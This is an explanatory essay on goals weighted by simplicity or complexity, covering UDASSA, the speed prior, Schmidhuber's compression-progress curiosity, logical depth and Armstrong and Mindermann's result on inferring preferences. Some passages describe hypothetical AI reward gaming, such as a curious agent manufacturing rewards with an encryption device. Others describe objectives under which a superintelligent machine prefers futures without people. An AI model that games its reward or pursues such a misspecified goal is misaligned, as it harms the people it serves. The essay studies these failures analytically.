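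The theorem concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, whereas the items in a goal are worlds, people or projects. Later work partly addresses this limitation. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes a result by Ilango, Ren and Santhanam that links one-way functions to the difficulty of approximating Kolmogorov complexity for strings from any source that a fast program can sample. Such sources are closer to the data an agent would meet, but the result doesn't show that complexity is hard to approximate for the items in any particular goal.

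An agent might settle for a fast method that never gives a wrong answer but occasionally gives none. In their later paper, Liu and Pass examine such methods for deciding whether Kt(x) is at most a given number. They prove that no such method exists if and only if EXP ≠ BPP, the assumption that fast randomised programs can't solve every problem that ordinary programs can solve in exponential time. This assumption is weaker than the existence of one-way functions. If it is true, any fast method for Kt must either give some wrong answers or too often give none.

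For some related measures, no assumption is necessary. According to Lu and Oliveira, if the program for x may toss coins and only has to print x with a probability of at least 2/3, no fast algorithm can solve certain problems of estimating the time-bounded complexity.

*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the 2020 theorem as a limit on what efficient procedures can recover "from the input alone". An agent may have other sources, such as knowledge of how somebody made the string, or it may guess.

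### The elliptic-curve seeds

The seeds whose origin Anthropic explained in October 2026 had a less deeply hidden pattern. Their generator, drand48, is a standard routine on Unix-like systems and was never meant to be secure. Anyone who suspected it could have tried every second of 1997 and 1998 and the first 10,000 candidates for each, which is about 6 × 10¹¹ strings and perhaps a day's work for an ordinary computer. But the story about the joke sentence led people to look elsewhere, and a bounty for the answer went unclaimed for three years. The right procedure took little computation to run, but it was hard to find among the many that might have produced the seeds.

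The discovery shortened several descriptions at once. Valsorda lists ten published seeds that come from only six starting times. The seeds take 1,600 bits to write out in full, while the six times and ten candidate numbers take about 290. The generator's code should fit easily in the remaining 1,300 or so bits, since drand48 does little more than repeat one multiplication and one addition.

It also changed how much people had reason to trust the curves. Two cryptographers had described how to plant a hypothetical weakness, which would require 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. Valsorda calculates that the National Security Agency would have had barely 30 bits, even if it could have picked any starting time in those two years.

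The best description of a seed still depends on the computing budget. The P-256 seed, candidate number 1,842 from its starting time, is only the second to pass the known tests for a valid curve. In a language with those tests built in, "the second valid one" saves about ten bits, but testing the candidates takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second. This description is therefore available only if the budget is large enough, and under Kt the extra time adds more than the ten bits saved. A still shorter description may exist, because about half of the valid candidates don't appear among the published seeds, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones were left out.

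## Caring about worlds and people according to their simplicity

Some writers have proposed that people and whole worlds should count for more when a shorter program can specify them. The best-developed proposal is UDASSA, which Wei Dai put forward on an internet discussion list in the late 1990s and Hal Finney summarized. According to Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented the idea in 2011. A note added to Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) credits Dai.

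The name UDASSA combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". UDASSA began as a theory of which of many observers one should expect to be. It becomes a goal only if its weights represent how much the agent cares about each observer.

### Finding an observer in a world

The basic unit in Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* is the observer-moment, a stretch of conscious experience too short for any perceptible change. Rice suggests picturing a brain scan encoded as a string of bits. Finney calls the string's probability under the universal distribution its measure. Under the self-selection assumption, you reason as if your present moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with higher-measure moments more likely to be drawn.

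A brain scan would take an enormous number of bits to write out. Finney strongly suspects that the shortest programs for one have two parts. One part runs a universe in which observers evolve, and the other, the locator, finds a particular observer in it and prints that observer's state. The weight of observer o is then about

$$w(o) \approx 2^{-(\ell(\text{world}) + \ell(\text{locator}))}$$

Suppose the program for a world takes 1,000 bits, Ann's locator takes 300 and Ben's takes 310. Ann then has 1,024 times Ben's weight. The 1,000 bits cancel, so only the locators matter when the agent compares two people in the same world.

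If the agent finds a formulation of the physics of Ann and Ben's world that is 50 bits shorter, the weight of everyone in that world rises by a factor of 2⁵⁰. The ratio between Ann's and Ben's weights stays the same, but their world gains weight relative to all the others. If the agent instead finds a locator for Ben that is 20 bits shorter, Ben's weight goes from 1/1,024 of Ann's to 1,024 times hers.

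The shortest program may not have two parts. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that locating a book in a library of all possible books takes as much information as writing the book out. Likewise, pointing to a brain in a large enough universe might take as much information as describing the brain directly. Christiano replies that the weights apply to the experience itself, and that the world matters only because the shortest description of the experience seems to go through it. If an agent found a shorter description that bypassed the world, the weights would depend on that one instead.

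UDASSA is appealing partly because it copes with infinite universes. Nobody can divide a finite total equally among infinitely many observers. Under UDASSA, most observers need very long locators and get very little weight. Because the programs mark their own end, the weights add up to at most 1.

### How real something is, or how much one cares

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, asks what it means to put weights on possible worlds. If only one world is real, the weights might express beliefs about which one it is. If worlds are real to different degrees, the weights might measure those degrees. If all worlds are real, the weights might express beliefs about which one we are in, or how much we care about each.

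Dai finds all of these arbitrary. Weights held before observing anything should contain no information, but a universal distribution already contains the choice of a particular universal computer. Dai leans towards treating the weights as a measure of how much someone cares, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but admits that this may only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

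In Finney's version, the weights measure how real things are. He therefore expects the laws of physics to fit into a fairly short program. He also says we should be surprised to find ourselves as miniaturised or speeded-up minds, unless such minds are numerous enough to make up for their lower measure. If the weights instead express how much an agent cares, neither prediction follows, and the agent should do less for a miniature mind than for a full-sized one.

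The weights are part of what the agent values only if they measure care. Suppose the agent finds a shorter program for some world. If the weights measure reality, it has learned that there is more of that world than it thought, and its values haven't changed. If they measure care, the discovery changes a factor in the goal itself, or at least the agent's estimate of that factor. The agent may make the same choices in both cases.

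Dai had argued for the second view in 2007, in messages reposted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In Dai's thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer. He rolls a ten-sided die and will support your family if you guess correctly whether it shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer, and all the copies think alike. Across the ten possible rolls there are 100 copies of you, and 91 of them are in the world where the die shows 0, so the self-selection assumption gives that outcome a probability of 0.91. But Dai would answer that the die doesn't show 0, because that answer supports the family in nine worlds out of ten. The weights that matter belong to the outcomes you care about, not to your observer-moment, and Dai concludes that they can be subjective.

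One commenter doubts that UDASSA implies the figure of 0.91. Picking out one of the 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, so the copies may have to share one person's weight. Whether copying a mind adds weight depends on how the locator works.

Dai later suggested the name "universal measure of care" and pointed out that such a measure needn't be as simple as possible. If human values are complicated, how much we care about an observer may depend on things besides description length. A better compressor would then change only part of the weight.

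A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if people may care about worlds however they like, they shouldn't care only about the ones where everything goes well. Dai answered that people don't have such preferences. If someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would you spend all your money on lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where you win? If not, Dai suggests, you may already care more about simple worlds.

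### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano used UDASSA to solve a puzzle about simulated minds. A computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of a person. Someone slices it down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick, and both keep running the simulation. If the thick computer counted only as much as one thin one, the slicing would double the moral weight, and it's hard to say when in the process this would happen. If it counted as much as both thin ones together, some computers would matter more than others that run the same program.

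Christiano accepts the second option. If the locator is a coordinate, there are two equally short programs for the mind in the thick computer, one pointing to each layer. Slicing the computer leaves both programs in place, so the total weight stays the same. But discarding one layer removes one of the programs and halves the mind's weight.

Dai found this hard to accept. Suppose you live on the thick computer, and its keeper lets you choose between moving to a thin one and a coin flip that shuts you down on tails. Both options halve your expected weight, so by this measure you should be indifferent between them.

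Another commenter noticed that the result depends on the kind of locator. A program could find the computer at an early moment and then track it as it moves and changes. Such a program hardly needs to change when the computer loses a layer, so the mind keeps nearly all its weight. After a slicing, the program needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the weight and the total stays the same. Tracking therefore keeps the result that Christiano wanted without making thick computers count double.

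Suppose that, not counting the program for the world, a coordinate for one layer takes 100 bits and a tracking program takes 90. An agent compares a mind on a thick computer with a mind on a thin one by adding up the weights of all the locators it knows.

| Locators the agent knows | Mind on the thick computer | Mind on the thin computer | Ratio, thick to thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 2⁻⁹⁹ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2 to 1 |
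| Coordinates, and a tracking program for the thin computer | 2⁻⁹⁹ | about 2⁻⁹⁰ | about 1 to 512 |
| Coordinates, and tracking programs for both | about 2⁻⁹⁰ | about 2⁻⁹⁰ | about 1 to 1 |

The agent's preferences change even though the computers and the two people's lives stay the same. At first, it would sacrifice one thin mind to save one thick one. After finding the first tracking program, it would sacrifice hundreds of thick minds to save one thin one. After finding the second, it is almost indifferent between a thick mind and a thin one.

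Coordinates also make a person's weight depend on where they are. Rice observes that your weight would rise and fall as you walked around a park, since some places have shorter coordinates, although you wouldn't feel any more or less real. People near an easily described landmark would count for more. Christiano thinks this effect is smaller than it seems for a landmark like a supermassive black hole, because the program would first have to specify what one is.

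Rice also considers a mind run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Suppose someone simulates your brain this way and hides the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer is turning random-looking strings into other random-looking strings. Rice tentatively answers that the mind still has weight, but that the locator has to find the key as well as the computer. If this takes 200 more bits, the weight falls by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. Destroying the key needn't remove the weight, since a program that simulates the whole universe can read the key from before it was destroyed.

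An agent that cares about minds in this way could easily miss an encrypted one. It might switch off the computer running that mind to save electricity, and later find the key. As with the encrypted archive, the key would let the agent give a short description of what had looked like noise, but here it would be describing a person.

### Caring by the speed prior

A measure of care can also give less weight to universes that take longer to compute. In a 2002 mailing-list discussion, Dai considered someone who weights universes by Schmidhuber's speed prior. That person would give very little weight to universes in which quantum computers work, because no known method lets an ordinary computer simulate a large quantum computer quickly.

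Dai argued that this person wouldn't bother to build even a small quantum computer as an experiment. If they saw someone else's quantum computer working, they would go on acting as if quantum computing were impossible, because they care more about the universes in which they are hallucinating. Schmidhuber, as Dai understood him, treats the speed prior as a probability. Someone who took that view would conclude that they were probably hallucinating, and would act exactly the same way.

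Someone who used the universal distribution, which ignores running time, would have a reason to do the experiment, because it would let them act differently in universes where the machine works than in universes where it doesn't. If the machine failed, they could stop thinking about the universes where it works, but only because they could no longer affect those universes. For Dai, then, observations change which universes an agent can affect, but not how much it cares about them.

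More reasoning could still change the weights. Suppose the best known program for a universe with a 300-qubit quantum computer takes 2³⁰⁰ steps. Nobody has proved that a much faster one is impossible. If someone found a program of the same length that took only 2²⁰ steps, the weight of that universe under the S_Kt version of the speed prior would appear to rise by a factor of 2²⁸⁰, or about 10⁸⁴. Building a quantum computer might then look very worthwhile. The person would have changed their mind because of an algorithm, without observing anything new about physics.

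### When the total never settles

Each extra bit of program halves the weight, but the value at stake can grow much faster than the weight shrinks. Adding 300 bits divides the weight by about 10⁹⁰, and the same 300 bits can easily be enough to specify a population of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, if the program has time to produce it.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves a theorem about agents that give every computable hypothesis that fits their data a positive probability, where these probabilities don't fall faster than every computable function. If such an agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded.

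*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and assigns a utility to the whole sequence of its perceptions. The condition is now that the utilities are "computably unbounded" from above, meaning that, for any number, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a greater utility. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the utilities are also computably unbounded from below, it is always undefined.

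The proof uses a function that grows faster than any program can follow. List all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n prints. No computable function f can stay above B, because a program can refer to its own position in the list and print a number larger than f allows there. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then gives it perceptions worth at least the record number. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function, while the records infinitely often outgrow it. So in the sum

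$$\sum_q P(q)\,U(q)$$

over computable environments q, infinitely many terms are at least 1, and the sum can't converge. The same argument works with a million in place of 1, or any other number.

An agent with a growing computing budget would have a finite total at every moment, since it would have found only finitely many environments. But it could always find another that outweighed all the previous ones. Policy A might be ahead until the agent discovered an environment that favoured policy B by a factor of 10⁵⁰, and B might stay ahead until the agent found an even larger one. With the two projects, the shares could get worse before they reached their final values, but here there may be no final values.

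De Blanc thinks the simplest way to guarantee that expected utilities converge is probably to use a bounded utility function. Another is to consider fewer environments. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is its Kolmogorov complexity, utilities are unbounded but expected utilities are finite.

The 2009 theorem also assumes that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc calls this philosophically questionable, since it is like caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The theorem doesn't cover goals about other people, but they can have the same problem. If an agent weights each world by its simplicity and counts everyone in it equally, its total utility may not converge either, because short programs can produce worlds with enormous populations. UDASSA avoids this if there is a limit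 to how good or bad a single observer-moment can be, because the weights of all observer-moments add up to at most 1. Keeping the total finite this way requires giving people in the same world unequal weights.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward under the universal distribution, to other utility functions. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future matters less and less. But even with bounded utilities, the agent has to decide how to interpret programs in its mixture that predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. It could treat the stopping as a chance of death, or as ignorance about what comes next.

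In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 2 always gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 carries a one-half chance that everything ends. Later rewards count for less, and nothing after the end counts at all. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If the agent ignored the possibility of an ending and rescaled the remaining probabilities, action 2 would be worth 2, and the agent would prefer it. No algorithm can identify in general which programs will stop producing output, so an agent that treated a pause in output as the end could later find that the program was only slow.

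### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows what UDASSA implies, even in simple cases. He imagines ten identical people in ten rooms, which are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right. The people wear hats that get larger from right to left, and a pigeon singing a Britney Spears song sits on every second hat. Which of the ten people has the most weight depends on whether the shortest locator uses the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of, and no one can compute the answer.

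Finney replies that the measure can be approximated in practice, which is good enough for his purposes. Carlsmith answers that a rough estimate is useful only if it resembles the ideal calculation. A quick estimate of the chance of having Covid after a negative test resembles the full calculation, but a guess at the shortest locator doesn't. Carlsmith's objection seems right, and the problem is worse for an agent that acts on plug-in weights, because its guesses can be wrong by large factors and it will keep replacing them.

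Carlsmith also objects to the arbitrary choice of machine. Defenders reply that the choice makes only a finite difference, which he compares to a student excusing missing homework by saying they would have finished it in some finite amount of time. Some defenders answer that only simple, natural machines should qualify, but this requires a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on a machine. Others accept that the choice is arbitrary and call it a statement of what they care about. That answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the hope that mathematics could determine how much anyone matters.

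The universal distribution also assigns no weight to worlds that no program can compute. Dai gave this as one reason for abandoning UDASSA, and according to the 2007 messages, an AI built on it would never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever it observed. Some defenders would apply the distribution only to computable worlds, but they would then need another source of weights for the rest.

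Carlsmith's moral objection starts with a million identical Joes in numbered rooms. Suppose the shortest locator for each Joe is his room number in binary. On the machine Carlsmith uses, each extra symbol divides a Joe's weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, which is three symbols longer than room 1, so the Joe in room 1 counts 27 times as much as the Joe in room 10.

If these weights are probabilities, they lead to bad bets. Suppose someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and cares only about the present one. The weights make room 1 three times as likely as room 2. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 has an expected value of $5, so the person takes it both times and loses $40 overall.

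If the weights express how much the agent cares, they can't be faulted as mistaken predictions, but the agent might give Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. Carlsmith grants that such preferences are coherent, as is caring more about people in green hats, but Joe 100 would suffer just as much as Joe 1 from losing an arm.

Defenders reply that room numbers are an oversimplified example and that nobody knows the real locators, so in practice we should treat the Joes about equally. They can add that well-behaved weights for infinitely many people have to be unequal somewhere. Carlsmith accepts this about infinite cases, but expects any real locator to give some people much more weight than others in finite cases too.

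The reply from ignorance also works only while the agent is ignorant. Suppose the agent has been using binary room numbers as locators and then notices that 1,000,000 is 10⁶. If this shortens that room's locator from 20 bits to 12, then under the halving rule Joe 1,000,000 counts 256 times as much as before, while Joe 873,214, whose room number has no such pattern, counts the same as before.

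## Complexity or compressibility as the thing valued

Under UDASSA, a person with a shorter locator counts for more, but what matters is still how that person's life goes. Other proposals treat simplicity or complexity as good in itself. An agent with such a goal wants data it can compress, or objects that take a long computation to produce, so how much it values an object depends on which programs it has found.

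### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity uses two quantities of this kind. The first is the subjective beauty of data D to an observer whose state at time t is O(t). Schmidhuber writes that it is proportional to the number of bits the observer needs to encode D. Taken literally, this would make noise more beautiful than anything else, yet in his examples the beautiful face is the one that needs few extra bits. The formula therefore needs a minus sign:

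$$B(D, O(t)) = -L_{O(t)}(D)$$

Here the length on the right is the number of bits D takes, given what the observer's compressor has learned so far.

The second quantity, interestingness, is the rate at which beauty increases:

$$I(D, O(t)) = \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}$$

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) measures a melody's beauty by how few bits a listener needs to encode it, and its interestingness by how fast that number falls. Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits on Monday and 600 on Tuesday. The melody has become 400 bits more beautiful, and its interestingness has averaged 400 bits a day. If it still takes 600 bits on Wednesday, it is as beautiful as it was on Tuesday but no longer interesting. Schmidhuber writes, "Known beauty is boring." An agent that valued beauty would keep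 playing the melody, but Schmidhuber's agents value interestingness, so they look for another one.

### Each discovery uses up its own reward

The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations, and its compressor keeps trying to encode that history in fewer bits. Whenever it succeeds, the agent gets an internal reward, which in the simplest version equals the number of bits saved. A learning algorithm then chooses actions to maximize expected future savings.

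The reward compares the old and new compressors on the same history h:

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

where C(p, h) is the number of bits h takes with compressor p. Otherwise new observations could hide the progress. If a history of 5,000 bits grows by 1,000 and the agent then learns to save 400, the total has gone up to 5,600, but the agent has still earned 400.

For a fixed history, these rewards add up in a simple way. If its encoding shrinks from L₀ bits to L₁ and eventually to Lₙ, the total reward is

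$$(L_0 - L_1) + (L_1 - L_2) + \dots + (L_{n-1} - L_n) = L_0 - L_n \le L_0 - K(h)$$

The agent is rewarded only once for each bit it saves. A physicist who has used Newton's law to compress a record of falling apples gets no further reward for using it again on the same record. Compressing what Newton's law left unexplained may still bring a reward, which is why Schmidhuber counts general relativity as further progress.

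The inequality also explains why an agent of this kind gains nothing by sitting in a dark room. Its observations there are almost perfectly predictable, so L₀ is soon close to K(h) and there is little left to compress. In front of a screen of white noise, L₀ is enormous, but so is K(h). The reward comes only from data that the agent can't yet compress but can learn to compress.

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, from 1990, earned rewards for prediction errors, so they could keep earning rewards from white noise forever. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvements in the predictor.

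With plug-in weights, a discovery permanently raises an item's raw weight, but here it gives the agent only a temporary reason to value the data. Schmidhuber intends this, and says that a good learning algorithm must predict this decline in value and plan for it. Traditional algorithms are not guaranteed to do so optimally.

### Discoveries made to order

The agent may find easier ways to earn rewards than doing science. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Rayhawk with the point that some things are interesting by this definition but not to people. In a well-known example, the agent builds a device that picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts a million zeros with it, displays the result and then reveals the key. The key gives the agent a short description of what had looked like noise, so it earns a reward of nearly a million bits each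 time it runs the device.

By comparison, explaining the ten elliptic-curve seeds saved at most about 1,300 bits. The agent's reward for new data can never exceed the number of bits it first needed to encode them, so the device yields close to the maximum reward. The objection seems decisive against making compression progress an agent's only goal, but not against using it to encourage exploration in an agent with other goals, which is the main use Schmidhuber has in mind.

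Looks also argues that people, unlike such an agent, discount future rewards irrationally and prefer rewards arranged so that they don't tire of them too soon, a preference that often overrides their interest in compression progress.

### Valuing progress that hasn't happened yet

An agent deciding what to study next needs to know how much it is likely to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore redefine interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect in future. They consider how the shortest program for an object gets shorter as the permitted running time increases. Each drop in length is a breakthrough, and they ask how likely another is, given the breakthroughs so far.

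If the objects come from the universal distribution, the chance of further progress depends mostly on the time since the last drop, and hardly at all on the size and number of earlier drops. Time is measured here by the busy beaver function BB(k), the longest that any k-bit program runs before halting. Each increase of k by one without a drop roughly halves the chance of any further progress, so an increase of ten cuts it by a factor of about a thousand.

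BB(k) grows faster than any computable function, so no real agent could wait that long. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, giving each program up to 100,000 steps. The largest experiment covered about 2.3 billion programs. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last breakthrough increased.

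Under this definition, even an unsuccessful search changes what the agent values. If the agent spends a year on a file and finds nothing, the file's beauty and plug-in weight stay the same, but its expected progress falls and the agent moves on. This is usually sensible, but it can be a mistake, as with the elliptic-curve seeds, which someone explained after 26 years without a breakthrough.

### Logical depth

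A long list of coin flips has very high Kolmogorov complexity and a long row of zeros has very low complexity, but neither seems organised. Epiplexity is meant to measure organisation in bits of learnable structure, while Charles Bennett's logical depth uses computing time. Bennett (2012) argues in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that if an object's shortest program is its most plausible explanation, then the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

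One program may be only a bit longer than another and run far faster, so the definition allows some slack. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, write it as

$$\text{depth}_b(x) = \min\{\, d : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ within } d \text{ steps, and } \ell(p) \le K(p) + b \,\}$$

The minimum is over programs p that can be compressed by at most b bits. Roughly, depth is the running time of the fastest program that is almost as short as possible. The coin flips are shallow because a program that contains them in full is about as short as possible and runs quickly. The zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The first million digits of π are deeper because a short program has to calculate them.

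Bennett's slow growth law says that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process is unlikely to. For example, a flask of sterile nutrient won't suddenly turn into a bacterial culture. A flask seeded with one bacterium soon will, but most of the culture's depth was already in that bacterium, and copying it adds very little.

### Estimates that jump both ways

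An agent that values depth has to estimate it from the programs it has found. The simplest estimate is the running time of the shortest one. A more careful estimate takes the fastest program within, say, 25 bits of the shortest. Suppose the agent starts with a 500-bit program for some object and then finds three shorter ones:

| | Shortest known program | Its running time | Fastest known program within 25 bits of the shortest |
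|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 bits | 10⁶ steps | 10⁶ steps |
| After the first discovery | 480 bits | 10¹² steps | 10⁶ steps |
| After the second | 470 bits | 10¹³ steps | 10¹² steps |
| After the third | 460 bits | 10⁴ steps | 10⁴ steps |

A plug-in weight would rise with every discovery. The simple estimate of depth rises to ten million times its starting value, then falls to a hundredth of that starting value. The 25 bits of slack protect the second estimate from the first discovery but not from the other two.

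The amount of slack, b, is also part of the goal. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for some strings, raising b by one bit lowers the depth enormously. The largest such drop for strings of length n grows faster than any computable function of n. Two people who say they value depth could therefore disagree completely about an object because one allows 25 bits of slack and the other 26.

An agent could avoid the jumps by counting only the depth it has proved. According to Bennett, an agent can prove with exponential effort that a deep object is deep, but it can't prove that a shallow object is shallow. To prove that an object has depth at least d, the agent checks every program that might print it in fewer than d steps and shows that each one that does is too compressible to count. To prove that the object is shallow, it would have to show that some fast program can't be compressed much, which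 requires a lower bound on complexity that generally can't be proved. Proved depth therefore only rises, but the agent would treat most deep things as nearly worthless because it hadn't finished the proofs.

### An ethics of organised complexity

Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, propose logical depth as a basis for ethics that any being could accept, including robots and extraterrestrials. Logical depth measures what they call organised complexity, and they derive three imperatives: to preserve it, augment it, and promote whatever preserves and augments it. The third applies to itself. For example, a mathematician who proves a theorem adds organised complexity, publishing the theorem protects it, founding a library protects the publication, and supporting a government that funds libraries protects the library.

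On this view, killing a person is wrong because it destroys a structure that took a very long computation to produce. The last members of a species matter more than members of a common one, since nobody could recover what would be lost with them. Works of art and scientific theories also have value in themselves.

Vidal and Delahaye admit that strictly valuing people by their depth seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. They respond that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would cause serious social and political difficulties. But this defends equality by its social benefits rather than by each person's depth, so depth alone doesn't seem to give the answer they want.

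They leave open how to combine the depths of different things. An agent might maximise the depth of everything together, so a second copy of a book would add almost nothing, or it might measure each thing's depth separately and add up the results, which would count both copies. It could also raise the lowest depth, the highest depth or the product of all the depths.

Whether an agent wants to raise the lowest or the highest depth among its components determines how it reacts to a new estimate. Suppose it thinks that component A has a depth of 10¹² steps and component B a depth of 10⁹, and then finds a very short program that prints A in 10⁴ steps. An agent that wants to raise the lowest depth moves its effort from B to A, and one that wants to raise the highest does the opposite.

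Vidal and Delahaye describe a real case in which better algorithms reversed a decision. In the nineteenth century, people put great effort into compiling and publishing large tables of prime numbers. Today's algorithms generate primes so quickly that storing these tables wastes space, and it is now better to delete them. Part of the change is due to faster machines, which don't affect depth because depth is measured in steps, not seconds. But when somebody finds a faster algorithm about as short as the old one, the table's estimated depth falls, even though its primes are the same.

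Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that depth is uncomputable, but don't consider this a fundamental obstacle, because people already use approximations of Kolmogorov complexity. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because approximations of Kolmogorov complexity can improve in only one direction, while those of depth may not.

### Depth relative to human history

Benthall (2014), in *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, looked for a goal that would stop an all-powerful machine from ending human history. Let u describe the universe at some future time and h describe human history so far. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has h as an input. Benthall first suggested maximising

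$$f(u) = \frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}$$

The division by D(u) was supposed to penalise long computations that had nothing to do with humanity.

A commenter asked why the machine wouldn't overwrite human brains with a program for solving logic problems. Benthall answered that this would also raise D(u). The commenter then imagined people enslaved as parts of a giant computer. Benthall thought a world where everyone makes art about the human condition would score higher under the formula, but the commenter saw no reason to expect the two worlds to differ predictably in depth.

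Another commenter compared two futures that differ only in whether somebody stubs a toe. Nothing in the formula ranks the better one first. Benthall replied that the aim was survival, not comfort. The commenter answered that preserving humanity is the harder problem, because the formula has to rank survival above everything else a powerful machine might think of.

In the most serious objection, a spy combines a deep message with a random string of the same length, known as a one-time pad. Anyone without the pad sees only shallow noise, while anyone with it can recover the deep message. If the pad is part of h, the encrypted message has a high D(u/h) and a low D(u). Bennett mentions the same effect, in which a random string and its combination with a deep string may both be shallow, yet deep relative to each other. The ratio f can therefore be far greater than 1, although Benthall had assumed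 that it always lay between 0 and 1. A machine could raise f without any living people by scrambling the results of long calculations with random details from human records.

Benthall agreed that something was seriously wrong with the formulas and eventually turned to almost the opposite goal:

$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h)$$

This score is high when the future would take a long time to compute from scratch but much less time starting from human history. It doesn't seem to protect people either. A commenter in the same discussion had imagined robots that scan everyone's brain, store the scans on a well-guarded hard drive and kill everyone. If the drive holds all of h, its contents are as deep as h but take almost no time to produce from h, so they score about D(h). Benthall's rough inequality is D(u/h) > D(u) − D(h), so no future can score more than about D(h), which the hard drive nearly reaches.

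The score also depends on which programs the machine has found. Suppose it estimates that computing a future with flourishing people takes 10¹² steps from scratch and 10⁶ steps from human history, so its estimate of g is about 10¹². The machine then finds an equally short program that computes the same future from scratch in 10⁷ steps. Its estimate of g falls to 9 × 10⁶, and it now prefers a future without people that scores 10⁹.

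## Goals chosen as the simplest explanation of behaviour

Suppose a machine is meant to pursue whatever its owner wants, and has to infer this from the owner's behaviour. Many goals fit the same behaviour, so the machine picks the one that explains it most simply. Simplicity then determines which goal the machine has, rather than how much each item counts, and the machine may replace its whole goal if it finds a shorter explanation.

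### Wants and ways of planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could explain her call.

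In their formal model, a policy π specifies what a person does in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair of planner and reward fits the person if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Alice's whole policy π, including what she would do in hands she never plays, so watching her for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function fits π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π.

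A milder ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the planner. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour can't distinguish a reward function r from any function of the form

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the next situation and β the discount on future rewards, while h can be any function of the situation. In effect, the person gains some extra reward on reaching each situation and loses it on leaving. These gains and losses cancel, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so they don't affect any choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however much data the observer has from one environment. Observing optimal behaviour in enough different environments can remove it, but not when the planner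 is unknown.

An agent that guesses the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible result. Whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst results, and its opposite, −R. That gap is the largest regret possible. The agent's regrets under R and −R add up to it, so one of them must be at least half of it.

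### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Choosing the simplest explanation usually helps when many hypotheses fit the data. Here it favours pairs that explain nothing:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | They always do exactly what they want |
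| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | They always do what they least want |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that each of these is about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more bits than that pair. A few more bits turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. If the simplest pair took 1,000,000 bits and the two steps together added 300, none of the three would take more than 1,000,300.

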